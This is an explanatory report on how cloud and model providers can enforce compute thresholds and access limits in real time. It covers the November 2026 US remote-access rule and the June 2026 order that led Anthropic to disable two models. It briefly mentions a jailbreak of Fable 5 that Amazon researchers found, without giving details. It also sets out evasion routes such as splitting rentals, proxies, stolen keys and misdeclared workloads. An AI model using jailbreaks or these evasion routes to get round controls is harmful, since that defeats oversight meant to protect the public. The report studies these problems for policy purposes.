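# Technical and legal limits on real-time access enforcement in cloud and data-centre AI infrastructure

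## What real-time enforcement is and who can carry it out

In AI infrastructure, real-time enforcement means detecting a forbidden use of AI chips or models and blocking it before the threatened harm is complete. The companies that own the chips, rent them out or serve models over a network must carry it out, because many AI developers and nearly all AI users depend on machines they don't own. A government that wants to keep a sanctioned company from training a large model is limited by what those companies can observe and how quickly they can act.

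The idea of real-time enforcement developed around US export controls. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but once the chips arrive it has little say over who uses them or what for. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, policy researchers Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Commerce Department that a provider of rented computing, by contrast, can restrict it or shut it off at any stage, because the customer has it only temporarily. The provider does have that power, but most of the difficulty is in knowing in time when to use it. A November 2026 US rule also addresses remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

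### The computing itself

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. A server, or node, holds several accelerators, and a cluster links many nodes over a fast network so that they can work on one task together. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it occupies a cluster for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Engineers call either kind of job a workload.

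Regulators often measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the sum a provider would do for each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, at a utilisation (the share of peak speed a chip achieves) of 34%. The time needed also depends on numerical precision, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers at 1,979 trillion operations a second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). With that peak and the same utilisation, 60,000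 chips would pass the threshold in about 29 days.

A provider learns about a workload mostly through telemetry, which consists of hardware measurements, such as power draw and memory use, that do not show the customer's code or data. Logs are stored records of events, such as who signed in and which machines they received. The control plane is the part of a cloud that creates, authorises and stops resources, and it is separate from the part that runs the customer's work. Customers and their software often carry an access token, a short-lived digital pass that a system accepts as proof of permission until it expires or someone revokes it. Cutting off a customer therefore involves stopping any running machines as well as revoking the token or letting it expire, because neither step automatically accomplishes the other.

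### Who stands between the chip and the user

A data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how the supply chain works. According to Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, Crusoe, a developer of AI data centres, builds and co-owns the site and leases it to Oracle. Oracle owns the chips and rents the computing to OpenAI, which sells access to its models to end users. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the site's capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s.

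The landlord and the compute provider (the company that runs the chips and rents out their use) are often different firms. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialised AI clouds known as neoclouds, leases essentially all of its 49 data centres, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai. There may also be a reseller between the compute provider and the end customer. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that Microsoft rents some computing from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The neocloud's customer is then Microsoft, and the neocloud may not know who the end customer is.

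Model providers, which give customers access to a model through a network interface (API) without handing over the model itself, are mostly tenants too. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell the two developers' models through their own APIs, and the developer may lack operational control over the machines that run them. Epoch AI estimates that sales through these cloud APIs brought in 20–25% of the inference revenue from Anthropic's models in 2025.

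| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Electricity, cooling, who and what enters the building | Power or physical access, for a hall or a whole site |
| Compute provider | Account and payment details, chips rented, hours of use, telemetry; normally no code or data | An account, a machine, a network connection |
| Reseller | Its own customers' accounts and orders | Those customers' accounts |
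| Model provider | The account, each request and answer, the amount of text processed | A single answer, an access key, an account |
| End user | Its own requests and results | Its own use |

The actors in the lower rows can see more of the content, while those in the upper rows have less selective controls. For example, a landlord could stop a forbidden training run by cutting the power, but this would also shut down everything else in the hall.

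Compute providers have reliable billing data. Heim and colleagues judged it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify which hardware it has rented or how many hours it has used. But by design, providers do not inspect customers' code or data. When a customer rents "bare metal", machines on which the customer controls all the software, it is hard for the provider even to measure how busy the chips are, though it still controls the network.

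Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who runs the model. A model provider can read a dangerous request sent to it. If the user instead rents chips and runs a freely downloadable model on them, only the compute provider can monitor the activity, and it sees only telemetry. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that reading content in that setting might require advances in confidential computing (running work inside hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read), and doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. The compute provider can still watch for unusual amounts of inference, but this detects misuse only if it is large enough to stand out. If users run the model on their own machines, there is no intermediary to monitor them.

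### From a rule to a block

Suppose a rule bars a certain company, and any firm it controls, from training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Enforcing it takes seven steps.

1. The rule has to describe the forbidden use in terms that somebody can check.
2. Identification ties the cloud account to a real company and to whoever owns or controls that company.
3. Metering adds up how much computing the customer has used.
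4. Recognition of the workload establishes that the computing went into training, rather than inference or, say, a climate simulation.
5. Someone, or some program, decides that the evidence is good enough to act on.
6. The block stops the work and keeps the customer from starting it again.
7. A record preserves what happened, so that a regulator can check the decision and the customer can contest it.

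Not every rule needs every step. A provider can enforce a flat ban on a named customer without metering usage, and can cap how many chips a customer holds at one time without knowing what the chips are doing. Rules about purpose are hard to enforce because they depend on recognising what the chips are being used for, the step for which a compute provider has the least information.

The unit of a compute threshold also affects how easily a provider can enforce it in real time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, notes that a threshold can refer to total FLOP, FLOP per second or total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of how fast a chip computes. A provider can check a limit on speed against the list of machines it is currently renting out. A limit on total FLOP requires a running sum over months, and the customer may have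 used another provider for part of that time.

### How fast is fast enough

No fixed number of seconds separates real time from too late. What counts is the delay of the whole chain compared with the time the harm takes. Let H be the time from the start of the forbidden use until its harm is complete, and let D be the time from the same start until the work stops:

D = delay in metering + delay in recognition + delay in deciding + delay in blocking

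Enforcement is in real time when D is smaller than H.

In an example with invented but plausible delays, usage data arrive a day late, the provider needs ten days of telemetry before it trusts its conclusion, lawyers and managers take two weeks, and the shutdown takes an hour. D is then about 25 days, so the provider stops the 90-day training run with about 65 days left. With the same delays, it would stop the 29-day version with about four days left, and one more round of legal review would use up that time.

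The other extreme is a chatbot that gives a user instructions for making a weapon. The harm is complete once the user has read the answer, so H is only seconds, which is too short for a person to review the answer. Only an automatic check that runs before the text leaves the provider can work.

People use "enforcement" for three different things: preventing a use of computing, interrupting it, and discovering it afterwards. A provider prevents a use by refusing the customer at sign-up or, as Heim and colleagues suggest, by withholding a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It interrupts a use by stopping work already under way. Audits discover a use afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes audits that use allocation logs and billing records to establish how much computing each customer received. Audits can support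 a penalty or a refusal to do further business, and the prospect of either may deter some customers, but the model may already exist by the time the audit takes place.

Interrupting a training run may also fail to end it, because a customer that has kept a copy of the half-trained model can continue elsewhere. Heim and colleagues foresaw customers training a model in stages across accounts or providers, so they wanted providers to track the speed of each customer's computing as well as the total. A late block is still useful when harm accumulates day by day, as when a barred military laboratory rents chips for routine work, because it prevents the harm that would have followed.

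Claims about real-time control often concern only one step of enforcement. Heim and Egan write of "real-time adjustments and restrictions", which refers to blocking. The 2024 paper describes recognition: providers could use several of its techniques in real time to establish whether a customer's activity falls under regulation. Neither work adds up the delays across the full chain of steps.

### The four roles, and who performs them now

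Most later proposals draw on the work of Heim and colleagues, who treated compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, like banks that check customers and stop illicit payments. They gave providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

Providers already act as securers, protecting models and data from theft with guards, firewalls and the isolation of one customer from another. The paper judged this protection sufficient against opportunistic attackers and almost certainly inadequate against state-backed ones. Theft undermines enforcement because a thief can run the stolen model anywhere, out of reach of the company that would have blocked its misuse.

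Record keeping is the role providers perform most fully, because they have to bill their customers. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they include neither computing on a company's own premises nor any total across providers.

Verification means actively checking who the customer is and what its workload is, which providers do inconsistently. They collect names, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a customer can fake. Six interviews with commercial providers for the 2024 paper showed that firms often collect telemetry that could distinguish training from other work, and that they used it to tune their services. Using it to check compliance is a separate task, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists both the classification and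 the verification of workloads as unsolved.

Compute providers can enforce access limits by revoking a customer's account, which is highly feasible and widely done. In 2024, they could not block one particular model while leaving the customer's other work alone unless they looked at the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, but those services now carry out much of the finer-grained enforcement. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that all four meter each request, authenticate accounts, limit request rates, and offer or apply output filters. Anthropic's policy also provides for slowing, then suspending, then terminating a customer's access. Fifteen of the twenty governance mechanisms in Ansari's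 survey rely on technology already in commercial use.

That figure makes enforcement look somewhat stronger than it is, because it measures only whether a feature exists, not whether it stops anyone. Ansari also rated the same twenty mechanisms against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a state-level user. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, meaning an adversary that runs the service itself. These are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater who checked seven of the readiness ratings agreed exactly on five, so the order of these counts is more reliable than their exact values.

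A milder and more common version of the deployer problem arises when the customer and the compute provider belong to the same firm. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, for example, get much of their computing from their parent companies. Heim and colleagues noted that the two sides of such a firm have an incentive to collude. They suggested whistleblower schemes, prudential rules like those that bind banks, and direct inspection by the regulator.

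## Usage thresholds in law and what they require a provider to measure

The US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the main current attempt to limit how much computing a foreign customer can rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued it as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the public can still comment. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time (a capacity threshold). The best-known earlier thresholds in AI law are cumulative and limit or flag the total computing that goes into a model.

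### What the November 2026 rule covers

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, and the requirement applies wherever the data centre is. The foreign companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule's main target is Chinese AI companies.

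The ultimate-parent test treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese. BIS already applied this test to companies that buy chips. In May 2026, it issued guidance confirming that the licence requirement applies to such subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule extends the test to companies that only rent chips.

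The rule regulates transfers of chips and does not order anyone to cut off a customer's session. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it.

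The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip that has been in a Malaysian data centre for a year can be "transferred" without leaving its rack. If a data centre starts to provide significant computing to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster add that this applies even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

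Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Under the rule, an operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions". The government's leverage is therefore its control over the operator's future chip shipments, which matters much more to a growing cloud company than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

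BIS gives two main reasons for the rule. First, it argues that access to this much computing can be used to train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Second, it wants controls to be consistent, since a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them abroad. BIS's press release (2026) describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, likewise called remote access a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

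The loophole was large. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

### How many chips 12 million TPP is

US export law defines the total processing performance of a chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 in the TPP formula counts the multiplication and the addition in each operation separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Manufacturers usually count multiplications and additions separately too, so in practice TPP is the advertised rate multiplied by the bit length. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Advertised rates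 often assume "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros, but TPP uses the lower rate for dense data.

The H100's dense 8-bit peak gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its 16-bit rate is half as high and gives the same TPP. Since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 and for two of its racks, each holding 72 chips.

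| System | Peak rate that sets the TPP | TPP per chip | Smallest number above 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| GB200 NVL72 | about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second | about 40,000 | 301 chips, or five racks |
| GB300 NVL72 | about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second | about 60,000 | 201 chips, or three racks |

Groups of chips with equal TPP can train models at different speeds. The GB300's TPP is high because of its 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mostly for inference. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, 200 GB300s have a combined peak of about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, compared with 7.5 × 10¹⁷ for 758 H100s. A customer who must stay under the threshold would therefore do better to train on H100s.

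Three racks is very little by industry standards. The Abilene site, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, would pass the threshold by renting less than a thousandth of its capacity to Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero's criticism that the "low threshold covers almost any AI data center" is fair in that nearly all of them are big enough to exceed it, but a centre needs this particular licence only if Chinese companies receive that much of its computing.

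Operators also have to decide which data centres to count together. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large clouds connect their sites for these purposes. A company with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta is below the threshold at each site but above it if the sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

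A similar problem is whether to add customers' computing together. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would individually be well under the threshold, but their combined total would exceed it. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comment.

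### What an operator has to measure

For most rentals, an operator can apply the capacity threshold when it allocates machines. The control plane already records which customer holds which machines, because it has to start them and bill for them. Suppose a Chinese customer holds 600 H100s and requests 200 more. The control plane multiplies 800 by the H100's TPP of 15,832, gets about 12.7 million, and refuses the request or holds it until there is a licence. This requires the identity of the customer's ultimate parent, the TPP of each type of chip, and a list of current allocations across linked sites, but no telemetry. Because the refusal comes before the forbidden use starts, the delays that make interruption difficult do not arise.

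How often the operator must do this calculation depends on how it sells capacity. A provider that leases whole halls for three years can do it once, when lawyers review the contract. A cloud that rents machines by the minute has to do it on every request, because a limit on computing speed applies regardless of duration. A customer with 1,000 H100s exceeds the threshold whether it keeps them for an hour or a year. For such a cloud, an automatic quota set somewhat below the threshold is sensible.

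The calculation is much harder when customers share chips, as they do when they send requests to a model through an API. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and its stated concern includes running models as well as training them. If API access counts, the provider has to convert requests into a share of its chips. For example, if a provider serves a model on 20,000 H100s and a Chinese company's requests occupy 5% of them on average, the company is using 1,000 chips, which is above the threshold. At night its share may fall to 1%, or 200 chips, which is below the threshold. The result then depends on the period over which the provider averages usage, and the provider can only calculate it by metering usage continuously.

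The exception for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to display, is another reason a provider would need to observe what customers run on its chips. BIS exempts these systems because it doesn't regard them as the same threat to national security. But they run on the same chips as language models, and some of their largest users, such as ByteDance, also train language models. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use them to train a chatbot the following week. The operator would not have allocated any new machines, so its allocation check would not detect the change.

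With this exception, BIS has added a purpose test to a rule that could otherwise work without one. An operator that relies on the exception must either trust the customer's description or find a way to recognise workloads. This problem lasts throughout the rental, because under the provision on later changes of use, a licence may become necessary at any point.

Licences may also impose monitoring duties that are not in the rule's text. BIS will review applications case by case, and it has used licence conditions to control remote access before. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026), on exports of advanced chips to China, required the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. BIS could attach a similar condition to a licence for a Malaysian data centre, or go further and require usage logs.

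### Thresholds on total computing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known cumulative threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and takes on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. It can argue that its model does not present such risks despite the computing used, and the Commission can change the threshold. The article does not require a compute provider that rents out the chips to measure anything.

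The 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also required companies to report clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At 16-bit precision, that capacity is about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 130 times the level at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued that same month, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (the numbers that make up a trained model its developer has not released) if training had used more than that. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The rule's low-volume exception instead measured chips, allowing each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, according to Kelley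 Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, and a seller could have checked it from its own invoices. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

A short calculation shows how far apart the two types of threshold are. Take 760 H100s, just over the new capacity threshold, with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and a utilisation of 40%:

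760 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 381 days. Reaching 10²⁶ takes more than ten years. If the customer trains entirely with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, both times roughly halve. A customer with 10,000 H100s reaches 10²⁵ in 29 days.

The new rule therefore applies to rentals far too small to produce a frontier model in a reasonable time. This makes it harder for companies to evade the rule by splitting their rentals among unconnected providers (compute structuring), since each portion has to be small. But the rule also covers a good deal of ordinary commercial computing, and it doesn't prevent slow training. A Chinese company may rent 750 H100s without this licence for as long as it likes, and could train a model of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year.

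A provider that tried to enforce a cumulative threshold would face a different problem, because its billing records do not show utilisation. Renting 760 H100s for a year comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 45%. Only the second figure exceeds the European threshold, but the bill would be the same. On bare-metal machines, the provider may not be able to tell which figure is closer to the actual total.

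Even a perfect meter would not settle which operations count towards a model's training total. The AI Act's recitals include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, because all of these can improve a model before its release. A developer may carry out these stages months apart, generating data on one cloud, pre-training on another and fine-tuning in its own building. It may also abandon dozens of smaller experiments, and someone must decide whether those count. The developer knows which jobs led to the finished model, while each provider sees only the machines it rents out. It makes sense that the EU put the duty on the developer, although the regulator must then rely on the developer's own account unless someone else can check it.

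### When a provider "knows"

The November rule depends on what a company knows, which under export law includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists and awareness of a "high probability" that it exists or will exist. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. In its general guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information. Under the new rule, data centres and chip exporters must also do robust due diligence on direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control.

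The standard therefore gives a provider a reason to find out who its customers are, since refusing to do so won't protect it. If a Singapore company with no website orders 2,000 chips and pays from a bank account in Shenzhen, ignoring these facts makes the provider's legal position worse.

The "high probability" definition has a much less favourable effect on questions of use. Suppose that 1,000 customers say they qualify for the recommender exception, but 100 of them are really training language models. A provider builds a detector that catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers. It flags 95 violators and 45 honest customers, so each flagged customer has a 68% chance of being a violator. The definition does not specify whether 68% is a "high probability". For each flagged customer, the provider now has a written alert that an investigator could later produce,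 and it must choose between cutting off a customer that may be innocent and continuing with evidence of a violation in its files. Any real detector would create the same difficulty. A competitor with no detector has only the general knowledge, common to every business, that some customers lie.

The competitor would risk penalties if BIS decided that not monitoring workloads amounted to wilful avoidance. That finding would be hard to justify while workload classification remains an unsolved technical problem and the industry has no settled practice against which to judge the competitor. For now, the knowledge standard penalises a provider for ignoring ownership but gives it little reason to monitor use. BIS could improve the incentive by promising not to penalise providers that investigate an alert promptly and act on what they find.

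Companies further up the supply chain have responded by avoiding usage thresholds altogether. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms. This condition is much stricter than the law requires, but a seller can't know how a neocloud will allocate its machines next year, and a total ban is easier to write into a contract than a limit of 12,000,000 TPP across linked sites.

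Before the rule came out, Nvidia tried a looser limit, telling foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Revenue is a poor proxy for capacity. If an operator rented out 10,000 H100s at a uniform price and earned 49% of its revenue from Chinese tenants, it would be renting them 4,900 chips, more than six times the number that now triggers the licence requirement. Nvidia has since warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

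### Objections to the rule

The legal objections concern past projects as well as future ones. Morrison Foerster say that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that signed Chinese tenants before November can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions and argue that they relied on the government's own reading of the law. If BIS prevails, an operator could face consequences for rentals it had good reason to consider legal at the time.

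The rule has also drawn complaints about cost. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the disruption may come from the rule's separate licence requirement for shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of how much computing goes to Chinese tenants. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

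Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share could be as high as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. No public data exist to narrow this range, which suggests that the ownership checks will take a lot of work.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Because BIS must administer a rule it says it didn't write, operators may have to wait for it to explain terms such as "linked". Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, less than a month before existing operators need their licences, so these operators may have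 to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

Critics who want stricter controls object that the rule leaves a gap. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. A rule based on exports and foreign transfers does not easily apply to a chip that stays in the United States. Closing that gap would require a different legal basis, such as the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would bring remote access itself under export-control law.

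## Identifying the customer and the June 2026 order to block foreign nationals

Rules about who may use AI computing apply to people and companies, but a provider's software deals with accounts. An operator that rents out hundreds of chips can spend weeks finding out who owns a customer before signing a contract, but a model provider has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to answer a request, using only what it already knows about the sender. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

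### What a provider can check when a request arrives

A request to a hosted model carries an access key or token. The provider's software looks up the associated account, confirms that it may use the model, and runs the request. It can also check the network address the request came from, whether the account's payments are up to date and, for business accounts, which organisation registered. These checks are fast because the software only compares values it already has.

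A request carries no information about the sender's nationality or the customer's ultimate owner. The software can use those facts only if someone has collected them and stored them with the account.

| Fact | When a provider can learn it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Account | With each request | High for the account, low for the person using it |
| Network address | With each request | A rough guide to location, which a proxy can disguise; no evidence of nationality |
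| Payment | At sign-up and at each charge | Good for a transfer from a known company's bank account, weaker for a card |
| Organisation | At sign-up | Good for an established company, poor for a new shell company |
| Nationality and residence status | Only from documents collected earlier | Good if someone checked the documents, but few providers have them |
| Ultimate owner | Only from earlier research or the customer's declaration | Varies with the quality of company registers, and goes out of date |
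| End user behind a reseller | Only if the reseller collects it and passes it on | No better than the reseller's own checks |

A valid key proves only that the sender has the key. If someone steals it, the thief looks like a customer in good standing until they do something unusual for that customer, such as sending far more requests. Stronger sign-in methods, like a physical security device, make theft harder. They show that the same person has come back, which is useful only if the provider already knew who that person was.

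A proxy relays traffic, so the provider sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. Providers can block proxies they recognise, but many companies route their own staff through similar services, and a provider that blocked them all would lose many permitted customers.

A customer's ownership can change after the provider checks it. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore start-up in March, a provider that checked the start-up in January still has the old owner on file. The due-diligence duty in the November 2026 rule gives data centres a reason to check again, but nothing in the start-up's requests would prompt them to.

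Resellers and software companies also stand between the provider and the end user. A company that builds an app on Claude sends its users' requests through its own account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that export compliance may have to extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts to a controlled model. When an agent works through a list of tasks overnight, nobody is at the keyboard, and its requests look the same whichever employee wrote the list.

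A provider can require its resellers to identify their customers and attach a label to each request. The provider would then depend on resellers that lose a sale whenever they find a problem. Audits and the threat of losing the contract would help, but neither would work in the time it takes to answer a request.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic had given it only to a limited group. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that a week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced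 models.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The concern was that attackers could use Fable 5 to find and exploit flaws in software.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company that specified transactions now need an export licence. It has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named no buyers in Anthropic's letter, which required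 a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties if it did not. The company disabled both models for all customers the same day and left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the two disabled models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

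### Why Anthropic blocked everyone

Anthropic's software only had to check the model name in a request to block everyone, but it would have needed data on each user's legal status to block only foreign nationals.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says only that the company had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, blocking only foreign persons at short notice was not technically feasible. This technical explanation is convincing by itself, though Reddie notes that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose.

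Blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the export regulations don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A French citizen with permanent residence in Boston could use Fable 5, while a French student there without it could not, even though both have French passports.

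To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a provider has 10 million users at US addresses, 5% of whom are foreign persons in the legal sense. A location filter would admit all 500,000 of them. If the provider instead checked documents with a 1% error rate in each direction, it would admit 5,000 foreign persons and turn away 95,000 people who are entitled to use the model. Checking everyone would take 100 days at 100,000 checks a day. The order made no allowance for error, so admitting each of those 5,000 foreign persons could have been a violation.

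A provider in this position can still achieve a selective block by shutting everyone out, then readmitting users as they prove their status. This stops the forbidden use immediately, but permitted users also lose access until they are readmitted.

Even a total block is complete only when every sales channel has applied it, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for all users, but did not describe how these partners switched the models off or how long they took. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find out whether any provider was still routing requests to the two models through "managed services or secondary platforms", and to check aliases and fallback settings. An alias is a general name, such as "latest version", that software translates into a particular model, so a company could have been calling Fable 5 without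 naming it in its code.

The block came soon after the letter, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 since 9 June. Anyone who had used the jailbreak to find a software flaw in those three days still knew about the flaw.

### Partial exemption and withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. The exemption covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and the organisations' "foreign national employees" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls stayed in force for all other organisations and for Fable 5.

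Anthropic could apply this selective rule because it depended on whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, so nobody had to sort an approved company's engineers by citizenship. The two-week gap between the letters is therefore a poor measure of how long a selective block takes to build. Negotiation probably took up much of that time.

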